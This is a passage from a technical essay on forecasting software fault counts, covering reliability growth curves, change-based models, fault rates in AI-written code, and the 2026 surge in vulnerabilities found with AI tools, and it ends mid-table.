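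That forecast takes everything except the line count from the previous release, and such numbers do not always hold for the next one. Wood's estimates imply that, in 1,000 hours of testing, Tandem's testers had about a 13% chance of finding any given fault in Release 1, 10% in Release 2, 23% in Release 3 and 14% in Release 4. An analyst who used the Release 1 rate for Release 4 would have estimated a total of 53 faults at the end of testing, close to the 51 that people eventually found. Using the Release 2 rate for Release 3 would have given 150, when the true total was 81. The data available beforehand do not show which rate could safely be reused.

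Some researchers skip the growth curve and predict a release's faults directly from measures of how much the code has changed. Özkan and colleagues did this for the networking projects ONAP and ONOS. They measured 43 properties of the code on the day when programmers stopped adding features, and kept those that had risen and fallen with the fault counts of earlier releases. The number of commits, which are the batches of changes that programmers save, was among the best. These are their figures for six ONAP releases:

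| ONAP release | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, millions | 8.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Commits | 7,474 | 10,504 | 7,138 | 4,186 | 2,675 | 2,364 |
| Faults | 1,681 | 1,862 | 920 | 887 | 484 | 282 |
| Faults per 100 commits | 22 | 18 | 13 | 21 | 18 | 12 |

Releases 1 and 10 were the same size, but Release 1 had six times as many faults. The number of faults per 100 commits varied much less, between 12 and 22. Part of the drop in Release 10 may be because it was the newest release when the researchers collected the data, and users may still have been reporting faults in it.

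Özkan and colleagues got a median error of 12% for ONAP, compared with 50% before they required that every measure could only raise the forecast and that a release with no changes would have no faults. They chose between the versions by their errors on these same releases, so 12% is probably optimistic for future ones. The rule that no changes means no faults also conflicts with the carry-over balance. In the hotel example, a release without changes would still have 23 or 90 faults from earlier upgrades for users to report.

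They also tested whether they could use an older project's data to forecast faults in a younger one. With data from ONOS and any earlier ONAP releases, the forecasts for the first three ONAP releases were off by 8%, 48% and 11%. These errors are surprisingly small for two projects of such different sizes, but three releases are too few to rely on.

Graves and colleagues had already compared change and size in much more detail. They studied a 1.5-million-line part of a telephone switching system with 80 modules, which programmers had changed about 130,000 times. Using only information available by the end of March 1994, they tried to explain how many faults each module would have over the next two years. Their error measure is lower for better predictions:

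| Information used | Error |
|---|---|
| None (every module gets the same number) | 3,109 |
| Lines of code | 1,271 |
| Number of past changes | 985 |
| Number of past changes and lines of code | 980 |
| Faults in the previous two years | 757 |
| Number of past changes and age of the code | 697 |
| Each past change, weighted by its size and recency | 631 |

A module's length added almost nothing to predictions of its faults once the number of past changes was known. The number of faults rose in proportion to the number of changes. Among modules with the same number of changes, those whose code was on average a year older had about a third fewer faults. Assuming that each module would have the same share of faults as before gave predictions that were hard to improve on. The most successful model gave each change its own weight, which roughly halved with each year after the change.

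That last number was unstable. In the model that best fit a different one-year period, a change made three months earlier had only 5% as much influence as a new one. For a given number of problems, the team working on the international version also filed about four times as many reports as the team working on the American one, so a fault rate per change from one team would have been useless to the other.

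These results concern how faults are distributed among modules, and they support a forecast of the total only indirectly. Graves and colleagues scaled the predictions of the model that used past faults and the one that weighted changes to match the number of faults that occurred, which nobody could have known in March 1994. Their work gives good reason to measure inflow by changes instead of size, but the number of faults per change still has to come from the project's own record.

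### Many parameters, few faults

Each refinement adds parameters for the analyst to estimate. The exponential curve has two, and it was already unstable on Tandem's Release 3, where testers found 61 faults. The two-stage method has four. With one curve per feature, a team that adds one feature in each of 40 sprints has 80 parameters, and the lighting system had only 270 faults to estimate them from. Özkan and colleagues got some of their best ONAP forecasts from only the four preceding releases, apparently using five measures of the code, which would mean fitting five parameters to four data points.

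The National Research Council recommended a compromise between models that use only time and models with hundreds of explanatory variables. For large systems whose code changes during testing, it favoured adding the amount of changed code, and perhaps its age. For Bellcore's data, one extra parameter was enough to explain why fault discovery sped up and then slowed down.

Another approach is to use Bayesian methods, which let releases or features share information. Van Driel and colleagues assume that the fault totals of all the features come from one common distribution, and the detection rates from another. The model estimates these distributions along with the individual curves. A feature's curve depends mostly on its own reports when it has many, and stays close to the average of the others when it has few.

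Suppose earlier features had 20 faults on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the first reports on a new feature suggest 60, give or take 20. The usual way to combine these figures is to weight each by one over its squared uncertainty. The earlier average then counts 16 times as much as the new feature's own estimate, and the combined estimate is about 22. As more reports come in, the new feature's own estimate becomes less uncertain and gets more weight.

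This also removes the infinite estimates that often occur early in testing, because the other features make a huge total implausible. Van Driel and colleagues found that the features were fairly similar in both of their test cases, which is when sharing helps most. If the new feature really does have 60 faults, because a new team wrote it or because it is much more complex, the method will underestimate the total until there are enough reports to outweigh the past data.

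### Faults in code written by AI

Since 2025, AI agents have written a growing share of new code, so past fault rates may no longer apply. The number of new faults is the number of code changes multiplied by the average number of faults per change, and researchers have started to measure both.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) for 90 days after maintainers accepted them. Kraishan used reverts, which undo a change, as a sign of faults.

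| Author of the change | Median lines changed | Share with a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 52 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |

Only the figures for Codex and Devin differ from the human figure by more than chance would explain. The human changes came from projects that also used agents, but people choose which tasks to give to an agent, so easier tasks could explain a low rate. Reverts are also an imprecise measure of faults. Kraishan looked for messages that resembled a revert among later commits to the file that had changed most. This method could count the revert of someone else's change, and it would miss a fault that a programmer fixed by rewriting the code.

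Claude Code's pull requests were reverted about as often as human ones, but they were more than nine times as long. A model that counts faults per changed line, like the one at Bellcore, would therefore need a much lower fault rate for Claude Code's changes, while a model that counts faults per pull request could keep its existing rate.

Other comparisons also find similar fault rates in code from AI agents and from people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 accepted pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The study also found that people mainly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks. *Detecting AI Coding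 Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that agents' commits came shortly before bug fixes less often than their share of all commits would predict. But people reverted commits by one agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than human commits.

By contrast, the *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* from CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, found about 1.7 times as many problems per pull request in 320 pull requests written with AI as in 150 written by people alone. Because the report counted problems per pull request, larger changes could account for part of the gap. The problems were found by reviewing the code, not reported by users as failures.

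The evidence on the amount of code is more consistent. The census found that OpenHands commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that the largest commits were almost twice as common when an AI agent had helped. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) compared agents and found that most introduced a similar number of problems per thousand lines, so their totals differed mainly because they changed different amounts of code. Most of these measurements cover 2025, and agents have improved quickly since then, so an analyst would do better to measure the rate in the project's own recent upgrades.

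If agents double the amount of changed code and the number of faults per line stays the same, the hotel's inflow rises from ten faults per upgrade to 20. The stock of remaining faults eventually doubles too, from 23 to 47 if people find 30% in each cycle, or from 90 to 180 if they find 10%. The number of faults found per cycle rises gradually. In the first cycle after the change, people find 13 faults at the 30% rate and 11 at the 10% rate. The count takes seven upgrades to reach 19 at the 30% rate and 22 upgrades at the 10% rate. With an upgrade every two weeks, 22 upgrades take about ten months, during which the count understates how fast new faults are coming in.

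## When discovery speeds up or slows down for other reasons

New code changes the number of faults to find, but a growth curve can also bend just because people search harder in some months than in others. Analysts cannot separate the two causes using trouble reports, because each week's count is the number of remaining faults multiplied by the detection rate.

Suppose a program has 100 faults, nobody adds code, and each fault has a 2% chance of turning up in any week. After 20 weeks about 67 faults remain, and testers find 1.3 a week. Then the company searches five times as hard. Each fault now has five such chances a week, or a combined chance of 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%, so testers find about 6.4 faults a week in the same code.

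An analyst who saw only the counts might conclude that programmers had just added about 250 faults, because at the old discovery rate of 2% a week it takes 320 faults to produce 6.4 finds a week. Later counts would show whether there were more faults or the testers were searching harder, but slowly. Weekly finds would fall by about 10% a week if the testers were searching harder, and by 2% if there were more faults. After ten weeks they would have found 42 faults in the first case and 59 in the second, a gap only about twice the usual random scatter in such counts.

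The exponential curve can go wrong in either direction. These are the maximum likelihood estimates if effort changes after week 20 and the counts follow their averages exactly:

| Search effort after week 20 | Five times higher | Five times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Week of the estimate | 24 | 40 |
| Faults found by then | 55 | 38 |
| Faults that really remain | 45 | 62 |
| Remaining faults according to the curve | infinite | 3 |

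When discovery speeds up, so many faults turn up late that the average discovery time is past the half-way point. A slowdown is more dangerous, because an estimate of three remaining faults looks like a reason to release.

Statisticians call discovery non-stationary when the detection rate changes over time like this.

### Users who come and go

After a release, users do most of the searching, and their number rises and falls. Suppose an app has 100 faults, and for every thousand people who use it in a given week, each fault has a 0.5% chance of turning up. People adopt the release gradually and leave when the next one arrives:

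| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, thousands | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| New faults found | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| New faults per thousand users | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The number of faults found each week drops by four-fifths between weeks 4 and 6, although 86 of the 100 faults are still in the app. The number found per thousand users barely changes.

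Dey and Mockus, in *Modeling Relationship between Post-Release Faults and Usage in Mobile Software*, studied this effect in 169 releases of an Android app for office calls and meetings, using daily counts of users and crashes from Google Analytics. The number of new users and the release date best explained how many crashes a release had, while how long or how often each person used the app made little difference.

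In one study, crashes rose with the 1.3 power of the number of new users, so a release with twice as many new users would have about 2.5 times as many crashes. A simpler regression on the same data gave a power of 0.66, or about 1.6 times as many, but several of its inputs rose and fell together, which makes such estimates unreliable.

Dey and Mockus propose crashes per user as a measure of quality that does not depend on popularity. If crashes really grow as the 1.3 power of new users, dividing by users removes only part of the effect of popularity, since a release with ten times the new users would still have twice as many crashes per user. In their data, however, crashes per user depended only on the release date. Their results also concern failures rather than faults, and one fault can crash thousands of phones.

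### Test schedules and release dates

Before release, the amount of testing varies too, which is why Wood plotted Tandem's faults against hours of execution instead of calendar weeks.

Releasing more often shortens the time people spend searching each version for bugs. In 2011, Mozilla went from releasing roughly one major version of Firefox a year to one every six weeks. Khomh, Adams and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, compared versions from before and after the change, using crash reports from 2010 and 2011. Version 3.6 had nearly twice as many bugs after release as versions 4.0, 5.0 and 8.0. But when they divided each version's bugs by the number of days until the next version, they found no significant difference between the two schedules.

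That correction assumes that each version had about the same number of users per day. It also doesn't account for how long the software runs before crashing. Versions on the faster schedule typically crashed after 360 seconds, compared with 660 seconds for those on the old schedule. To explain the difference, one Mozilla engineer pointed to large projects that happened to start around Firefox 4, and another suspected the extra work of merging many separate branches of code.

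Each Firefox version also moved through four channels in turn, with about 100,000, one million, ten million and over 100 million users. Because each step brought about ten times as many users, a plot of faults against calendar time could show a burst of new faults at each one. After the switch, programmers fixed bugs faster but fixed a smaller share of them, leaving the harder ones for later versions.

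### AI search tools in 2026

A much larger shift came in 2026, when AI systems began finding many security flaws, or vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit. The public catalogue of these flaws, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), gives each entry its own identifier.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. The count varies by source. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck on that day and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU the next morning. CVE.ICU's total for 2025 was 48,150.

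Most of the increase came late in the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, had 57,883 entries for the first eight months, or about 7,200 a month. Subtracting that total from CVE.ICU's mid-November figure gives about 16,000 a month since the start of September, though the two sites may count slightly differently.

#### More entries in the catalogue

Part of the rise had nothing to do with finding flaws. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, broke down the entries from the first four months by the organisation that issued them:

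| Issuing organisation | January–April 2025 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 |
| Linux kernel | 804 | 1,022 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 |

GitHub was giving CVE identifiers to flaws it had already listed under its own numbering, and VulnCheck was issuing them for flaws that no other organisation had claimed. Gamblin attributes almost all of the excess over an earlier forecast to these two sources, and estimates that flaws found by AI made up less than 1% of the total at that point.

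Published counts therefore depend on a third factor:

published flaws = remaining flaws × detection rate × share that someone publishes

Publishing habits also affect the dates. Organisations published 42.8% of the entries on Tuesdays and Wednesdays and 8.1% at weekends. The busiest day was 25 March, when 619 entries appeared because three large issuers published batches at once.

The share can change again at any time. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group memory faults found by its own staff under a single CVE identifier and now publishes each one separately. This raises Firefox's count even if its staff find no more faults than before. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to request identifiers for flaws they find themselves.

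#### More flaws found

By summer, the increase at individual companies was too large for cataloguing to be the main cause. Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 security flaws in one Chrome update, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449, up from 309. Microsoft disclosed 642 flaws that month, nearly five times as many as in July 2025.

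Google itself reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws. Chrome's director of engineering credited better AI models and a matching investment in using them. Both had changed, so we cannot tell from the figures how much each contributed.

Nobody knows exactly how many of the year's flaws were found with AI. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers told a reporter that AI-assisted searching caused most of the increase. But by 9 November, VulnCheck had credited 442 entries to Anthropic, an AI developer with a large search programme, or about 0.5% of the year's total. Cornelißen attributes the rest to the many researchers and companies that search code with AI tools. Outsiders cannot check the share because the catalogue has no standard label for flaws found with AI.

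Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI has changed the kinds of flaws that people find as well as the pace. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, summarises its figures. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Gamblin's count for January is 4,283, so the two analyses evidently count differently. Google compared flaws that AI had probably found with the others:

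| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Allows remote code execution | 50% | 26% |

Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. The researchers think the difference is largely because research programmes tend to aim the tools at sensitive parts of a system. Woollacott (2026) also reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, slightly faster than the total.

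This means detection rates rose much more for some faults than for others. A growth curve with one detection rate for all faults cannot describe that, and fitting one to the total may give poor forecasts for both serious and minor faults.

Individual projects differ widely. At curl, confirmed flaws were arriving about six times as fast in early 2026 as in 2025. The Linux kernel's catalogue entries grew by only 27% in the first four months of the year, even though reports to its private security list had multiplied.

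### Whether the stock is running out

People who see these numbers disagree about what they imply for the faults that remain.

On one view, the AI tools are working through a finite backlog. Programmers made many of the mistakes long ago, and each repair removes one for good. According to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026), some of the 271 flaws that an Anthropic model found in Firefox were up to 20 years old. Salivio's *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security teams, also attributes the increase to changes in how people find and report flaws, not to worse software. If that is right, the number of reports should fall once the tools have covered the old code. Hendrix and Faler list a news report from 9 November in which Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development,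 saw signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

On the other view, each better tool reveals faults that the previous one could not find. The best evidence comes from Firefox. Gamblin reports that Anthropic's models found 22 flaws that Mozilla patched in version 148, and that a newer model then found 271 older ones, patched in version 150. Arghire's *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in late October, version 159 still contained 167 security patches. The following month, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported results from another company's model.

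This can happen when faults are very rare. In 10,000 hours, testers would probably find none of the 500 obscure faults imagined earlier for Tandem's Release 1. With a tool that made each fault a thousand times as likely to turn up, they would find about 316 in the same time.

The two views are compatible if "the stock" means the faults that a particular tool can find. Each tool can exhaust its own stock, and the next tool starts on a larger stock. The Firefox sequence fits this pattern better than a single backlog that one sweep had nearly emptied. But it is weak evidence, because Mozilla was also adding code, changing how it counts and releasing more often, and some of the 81 flaws may be recent.

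Chrome's numbers are also hard to interpret. An update in late October fixed 52 flaws, down from 433 in July. The drop fits the first view, but Chrome moved to a two-week release cycle in September, so the two updates may cover different amounts of work.

### Evidence that would settle it

#### Finds per unit of search effort

If the same tool searches the same code twice with equal effort, a shrinking stock produces fewer finds the second time. Say it finds n₁ faults in the first run and n₂ new ones in the second. If all faults are equally easy for it to find, the number it could find in total is about

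n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

If a tool finds 60 faults in its first run and 30 new ones in its second, the estimated total is 60² / (60 − 30) = 120, so 30 remain. If the second run finds 57, the estimated total is 1,200, and the tool has found only about 10% of them. The estimate covers only faults this tool can find, and it tends to be too low because the first run finds the easy ones.

To tell whether a change in the discovery rate reflects the number of faults left, an analyst needs to know how much searching took place, for example in hours of computing. The public counts for 2026 don't include this. If a company doubles its computing and finds twice as many faults, the stock of remaining faults has hardly shrunk, but if it needs ten times the computing to find twice as many, the easy faults are probably running out.

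#### The age of the faults

Suppose every upgrade adds the same number of faults, and before the next upgrade people find a share p of all the faults present. Once the number found between upgrades levels off, the newest upgrade accounts for a share p of those finds. In the hotel example, where p was 30%, that was three finds in ten.

We can therefore measure p from the ages of the faults found, but not from their number. If p rises from 30% to 80%, the number of faults left after each cycle eventually falls from 23 to between two and three, and eight in ten of the faults found then come from the newest code. While the tools are still clearing the backlog, most of the faults found are old. If this continues for a long time, the backlog is large or better tools keep making more old faults detectable. However, a report of faults "up to 20 years" old gives little information about their typical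 age.

#### Rediscovery

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same works for faults. If one team finds n₁ faults, another independently finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the total is about

n₁n₂ / m

If one team finds 60 faults and another finds 40, with 24 in common, the estimated total is 100. The teams have found 76 different faults, so an estimated 24 remain. If they had only four in common, the estimated total would be 600, but it would be very uncertain, because an overlap of two would give 1,200 and an overlap of seven about 340.

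The formula works only if the teams are independent, and in 2026 they often were not. When researchers run the same tools on the same code, as many of those reporting Linux bugs do, the formula underestimates the total number of faults. It also underestimates the total when some faults are easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones. OpenAI's count of 81 Firefox flaws cannot be used in the formula because it leaves out any flaws that its model found but others had already disclosed. Companies would need to publish complete lists of the flaws they find, including duplicates.

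### Adjusting the curve

#### Effort and use

The most direct remedy is to build effort into the model. If w(t) is the effort spent at time t, the flow of new faults is

m′(t) = b w(t)[a − m(t)]

which gives

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bW(t)))

where W(t) is the total effort so far. This is the exponential curve with effort in place of time. In the example with 100 faults, four weeks at five times the effort count as 20 ordinary weeks, and 20 weeks at a fifth of the effort count as four. Both histories then lie on the same curve, and it levels off at 100.

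Measuring fault discovery against effort works only if an hour of effort represents the same amount of searching throughout. An hour with a new AI tool may equal a hundred hours with the old one, and nobody can know the ratio until the new tool has run for a while. A forecast also requires a plan for future effort, which managers may change.

After release, the analyst can set W(t) to the total time people have spent using the program. Dividing the count by usage is simpler, but it works better for crashes than for distinct faults. Suppose two releases start with the same 100 faults as in the app example. Users find 39 faults in one release over 100,000 user-weeks and 99 in the other over a million. Per thousand user-weeks, the more widely used release appears to have only a quarter as many faults.

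#### Change points

A change point is a moment when the detection rate or the stock of faults shifts abruptly. If the rate goes from b₁ to b₂ at time τ, the curve after τ becomes

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−b₁τ − b₂(t − τ)))

If the analyst doesn't know when the discovery rate changed, they can fit the model with each possible week as the change date τ and keep the week that fits best. One of many candidate weeks will fit well by luck, so the improvement in fit has to be larger than for a date chosen in advance to count as evidence of a real change. It is safer to use a known date, such as the day a Firefox version moved from one million users to ten million.

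Large shifts are easy to notice. If testers have been finding 1.3 faults a week, they would find six or more in a week by chance only about once in 400 weeks. A doubling usually takes a couple of months to distinguish from luck. Even when a shift is clear, the formula assumes that the detection rate changed. A model in which the stock of faults grew instead fits equally well at first, so the analyst needs outside information, such as the amount of changed code, to choose between them.

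#### Covariates

Covariates are measurements that may explain the detection rate, such as the number of testers, the number of users or whether an AI tool was running. A common form is

b(t) = b₀e^(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the covariates, and the analyst estimates the weights β₁ and β₂ from past data. The method lets gradual changes affect the curve, but it needs past data in which the covariates varied separately. If the company hired testers and bought the tool in the same month, the analyst cannot separate the two effects. Dey and Mockus had this problem with their measures of use, and their regression accounted for only about 44% of the variation in crashes (on a logarithmic scale). A tool that has never run before has no past data, so the analyst has to guess its weight.

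#### A shorter data window

The analyst can also discard everything before the shift. This needs no extra records but leaves little data, only about 22 finds in the example's four weeks after the increase. Chance alone would push their average discovery time past the middle of those four weeks about three times in ten, which would make the estimate infinite. After ten weeks there would be 42 finds and usually a clear enough decline in the discovery rate to fit, but the tools may have changed again by then.

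### Models built for vulnerabilities

Security researchers have their own curves, known as vulnerability discovery models. The best known is the logistic model that Alhazmi and Malaiya proposed in 2005. If Ω(t) is the number of flaws found by time t and B the total, then

Ω′(t) = AΩ(t)[B − Ω(t)]

and

Ω(t) = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

A sets the speed and C depends on the starting point. The curve is S-shaped. Discovery starts slowly because few people study a new program, speeds up as the program becomes popular, and slows as the flaws run out and attention moves to the next version.

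The formula treats those last two causes the same, although they have opposite implications for the faults that remain. A logistic curve fitted to the six weeks of data from the app with 100 faults matches every weekly total to within half a fault, but it levels off at about 15 faults. Discovery had slowed because users left. The curve is also symmetric, so discovery always peaks when half the total has been found. If AI tools cause a second peak years later, the model cannot fit both.

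Alhazmi and Malaiya also proposed a version based on effort, B(1 − e^(−λE)), where λ is a detection rate and E adds up the number of users in each period. This version can tell whether discoveries are slowing because users are leaving or because fewer faults remain, and with exact data it would recover the app's 100 faults. With real counts the total would be very uncertain, because users had found only 14. The version also assumes that search effort grows with the number of users, which was reasonable when outsiders found most flaws. But Google's staff reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws in July, and the browser's user numbers cannot explain a fortyfold rise in a year.

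The dispute over whether the stock of undiscovered faults runs out is older than AI. Rescorla, who proposed two further models in 2005, concluded that the available data did not clearly show that searching for faults improved software quality. Others have averaged several models, giving more weight to those that best fit a browser's record. This protects against choosing one wrong curve, but the average cannot allow for a sudden change in tools if none of the curves does.

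### Shifts that have not happened yet

All these methods either adjust to a shift only after it appears in the data or need someone to supply the future values of effort, use or tools. For example, FIRST predicted in February 2026 that the year would bring about 59,427 new catalogue entries, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* notes that the model allowed for an abrupt change in publishing patterns in 2017 and 2018. The records included that change but not the one in 2026.

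The 20,293 entries in the first four months gave little warning of the autumn's pace. They were close to a third of 59,427, the published median forecast for the year. Gamblin calls this 46% above forecast, but measures it against a February figure of 43,757 for the year instead of that median. Gamblin then refitted a model to data through April and predicted about 65,600 entries for the year, with 5,593 in November. The actual pace that autumn was around three times the November prediction.

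Gamblin anticipated the change, suggesting that AI-assisted searching would become significant in the second half of the year, but the calculation assumed that publishing would continue as before. Including this effect would have required an estimate of how much more the tools would find, and the data up to April contained almost nothing to base one on.

An analyst can still give a separate forecast for each plausible level of effort. For the program with 67 remaining faults, the forecast is about 12 faults found in the next ten weeks if effort stays the same and 42 if it rises fivefold. The manager then has to judge which level of effort is more likely, using information about budgets and tools that is not in the fault history.

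## How accurate such forecasts have been

At Tandem, the exponential curve's forecasts were within three faults of the actual number for three releases and off by 56 for the fourth. Researchers have since tested growth curves and competing models on many other projects. The expected error depends mostly on how far ahead the forecast reaches. Many studies, however, measure only how closely a curve matches data the analyst has already seen, which does not test its forecasts.

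### The next release

Li, Shaw and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical evaluation of defect projection models for widely-deployed production software systems*, collected the faults that users reported in 22 releases of four systems. These were a commercial operating system, a commercial middleware system (software that connects other programs), and their open-source equivalents, OpenBSD and Tomcat. The Weibull curve fit best in 16 of the 22 releases.

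An analyst can fit that curve only after the reports have come in, so forecasting a release that has not shipped requires estimating the curve's parameters in advance. Li and colleagues tried to derive them from earlier releases, using either a moving average of the past values or exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent values more weight. Both methods assume that the new release will behave much like the ones before it.

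Adding information about the software itself does not necessarily make forecasts accurate. *An Empirical Comparison of Field Defect Modeling Methods* combined a growth curve with measures of the software to forecast how fast users of a large commercial system would report faults, but the forecasts were not accurate. When the study tried to predict only the number of faults in the six months after deployment, simple ratios did better than more complex models. The Bellcore figures allow a team to carry forward its number of faults per changed line, which is a ratio of this general type.

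Other researchers have borrowed the detection rate from an earlier project. *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling* (Kim, Ryu and Baik, 2025) reviews this work and finds little evidence that outsiders can check. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a single data set, chosen by hand because it resembled the earlier project. Rana and colleagues applied it to car software but did not publish their data. At Tandem, a borrowed rate would have worked well for Release 4 and badly for Release 3.

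Forecasts based on measures of code change instead of a curve had median errors of 12% and 49% for the networking projects ONAP and ONOS, which is a rough guide to the accuracy of this method. A team planning support for an untested release should be prepared for an error of up to a half, and occasionally for twice or half as many faults as it expected.

### The rest of a release

Once some trouble reports have come in, an analyst can fit a curve to them and extend it to the end of testing, or to the end of the period in which users report faults. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Ullah, Morisio and Vetro', 2013) reports the broadest test of such forecasts. It covers 50 fault histories: 22 from system testing, ten from customer use and 18 from open-source projects. The study fitted eight curves to the first two thirds of each history and compared the forecast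 final count with the actual one.

The table shows how often each curve both fitted the early data well (accounting for at least 90% of the variation) and predicted the final count to within 10%. The inflection S-shaped curve is a variant in which each discovery makes further ones easier. The Gompertz curve is a general S-shaped growth curve.

| Curve | System testing (22) | Customer use (10) | Open source (18) | All (50) |
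|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection S-shaped | 10 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Musa–Okumoto logarithmic | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| Exponential | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Logistic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gompertz | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Yamada exponential | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Weibull | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

No curve met both conditions in even half of the histories. The logarithmic curve could be fitted to all 18 open-source histories but met both conditions in only one. The Weibull curve, which fit best in the study by Li and colleagues, came last, partly because the fitting program found no solution for 23 of the 50 histories. Ullah and colleagues conclude that the Gompertz and inflection curves predict well for all the open-source histories, but by their own counts the two curves do so in only 8 and 7 of the 18.

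Even a forecast within 10% of the final fault count can be poor, because that count includes faults already found when the forecast was made. By week 13 of 20 in the testing of Tandem's Release 1, testers had found 90 faults. The exponential curve, fitted by maximum likelihood and given the hours that testers went on to work, predicts about 15 more by week 20, but they found only ten. The error of about five faults is 5% of the final count of 100 but 50% of the new faults. A forecast of no new faults would have been off by only 10% of the final count.

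#### Choosing a curve along the way

No single curve predicts best for every project, so an analyst needs a way to choose one before the outcome is known. *Selecting the Best Reliability Model to Predict Residual Defects* (Ullah, Morisio and Vetro', 2015) shows that how well a curve fits the existing reports gives little help with this choice. Twelve weeks after the release of GNOME 2.0, a Linux desktop, users had reported 58 faults. All eight curves accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the weekly totals, but their predictions of the eventual total ranged from 59 to 1,743 faults.

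Their rule relies on stability instead. The analyst fits all eight curves and drops any that fits badly or predicts fewer faults than users have already found. Over the following weeks, the analyst keeps only curves whose predicted total changes by no more than 10% from one week to the next, then picks the highest total among those, because an overestimate does less harm than faults that turn up after a company has adopted the software. For GNOME 2.0, two curves were stable to week 16, with totals of 90 and 83. Both curves' forecasts for week 24 were within 2% of the actual number.

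Ullah and colleagues tested the rule on 21 releases of seven open-source projects, again forecasting the last third from the first two thirds. Based on the errors they list, the chosen curve had a median error of 2% of the final count and came within 10% in 18 releases. Using the exponential curve every time would have given a median error of 10% and come within 10% in 11 releases.

Part of the paper's explanation for this success is doubtful. The rule picked the most accurate curve in 17 releases. In the other four, according to the paper, it rejected the best curve because that curve's forecast was too low. Nobody could have known this two thirds of the way through, so either the explanation is imprecise or later data influenced the choice. The 10% limit and the other thresholds came from earlier work, and the paper does not test how much the results depend on them.

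A selection rule also cannot correct the error when every curve is wrong in the same direction. In six of the 21 releases, all eight curves predicted too few faults. The chosen curve was off by more than 10% in three releases, all among these six, and the errors were 16%, 25% and 27%. Heavier use or new code after the forecast could make every curve predict too few faults, since they all assume that neither will happen.

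#### Learning from artificial projects

Kim and colleagues tested a neural network on 60 fault histories, using only the first half of each to forecast the second. Because such a network needs many examples and few companies publish their fault records, the researchers generated artificial histories from four standard growth curves, added a little random noise, and kept those whose shape resembled the project being forecast. The network learned to predict each fault total from the previous eight, then used its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead.

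| Second half of 60 histories | Median error |
|---|---|
| Network trained on artificial histories | 11.9% |
| Best-fitting of six standard curves | 15.5% |

The network did better on 38 histories and worse on 21, with one tie. It also beat the same kind of network trained on real projects by up to 32%, more than its lead over the standard curves. This suggests the real projects were too few or too varied to learn from.

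The comparison may flatter the network, because the standard curve in each case was the one that fitted the first half best. GNOME 2.0 shows that curves with almost identical fits can give wildly different forecasts, and a stability rule might have picked a stronger rival. The study also has no simple rule for comparison. Tandem's Release 1, which is in the collection, gives an idea of how such rules perform. These are the average errors in the totals for weeks 11 to 20, forecast at week 10, if the analyst knows how many hours testers will work:

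| Release 1, forecast at week 10 | Average error |
|---|---|
| No more faults | 20% |
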